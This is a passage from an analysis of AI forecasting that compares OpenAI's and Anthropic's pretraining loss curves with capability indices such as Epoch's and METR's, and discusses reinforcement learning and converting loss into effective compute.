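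Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, reports METR's first reading, which was that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the earlier years. gw's explanation would predict this pattern for a company that never paused. AI assistance is one possible explanation for the remaining acceleration at Anthropic. The companies measured loss on different data, so the two curves are not comparable point by point.

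### Why loss and capability scores disagree

Pretraining loss measures only the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning comes later and doesn't change the base model's loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to relying on it alone. According to Techkoll, he wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly raised Anthropic's capability scores with almost no change in loss.

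Loss also barely changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5, which came before GPT-5.2. In METR's revised measurements, the time horizon grew from three and a half minutes to more than three and a half hours. A forecast of capabilities based on loss would have missed nearly all of this progress.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index, the MCI, changed pace then. On 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and their METR colleague Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a short research note, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so models that get better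 at using output can score higher even when loss hardly changes. The balance between these two abilities has varied among OpenAI's models.

For this to explain the steady index, progress in using output must have slowed just as pretraining improved. Suppose OpenAI's models used to gain 15 points a year, two from pretraining and 13 from better use of output. If pretraining's contribution rises sevenfold to 14, the total stays at 15 only if the other contribution falls to one. That would be quite a coincidence. The explanation is more plausible if pretraining matters little to benchmark scores, or if too few models have been released since February to show a modest change. METR had reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports and presented the idea only as a possibility.

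The two companies' records also suggest that neither measure is a reliable substitute for the other. At Anthropic, capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, while the rate of improvement in loss changed only moderately. At OpenAI, that rate changed dramatically with no visible effect on the capability indices. Kaplan's remarks confirm that reinforcement learning can raise the scores as much as they rose at Anthropic, which makes nostalgebraist's explanation more plausible, but they do not show how much of the change since late 2025 came from reinforcement learning.

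### Compute forecasting with a measured loss

Scaling laws relate pretraining loss to compute, so OpenAI's data bring back part of the older approach. In 2023, Barnett and Besiroglu used the same laws to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need, but they had to work from published models and assume that the laws would continue to hold. With a series of measurements from a leading developer, forecasters can check whether loss keeps falling as the laws predict.

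Converting a fall in loss into effective compute takes one more number, the irreducible loss for that text, which a forecaster subtracts to get the excess loss. With Chinchilla's constants, the conversion is roughly:

growth in effective compute ≈ (excess loss before / excess loss after)^6.5

If OpenAI's excess loss was 0.50 before the recent fall of 0.12, effective compute grew about sixfold, which would be ordinary progress for nine months. If it was 0.20, effective compute grew almost 400-fold, which would be extraordinary. The slope alone is not enough to tell which happened, and the exponent for OpenAI's code may differ from Chinchilla's, which came from ordinary text.

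The older approach also needed a threshold, and loss doesn't give one. When OpenAI released its graph, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Cotra had based her guess at the threshold on the brain, and Barnett and Besiroglu had based theirs on how much text a judge would need. A forecaster can use OpenAI's curve to project next year's loss without either guess, but still has to find out what a model with that loss can do after reinforcement learning.
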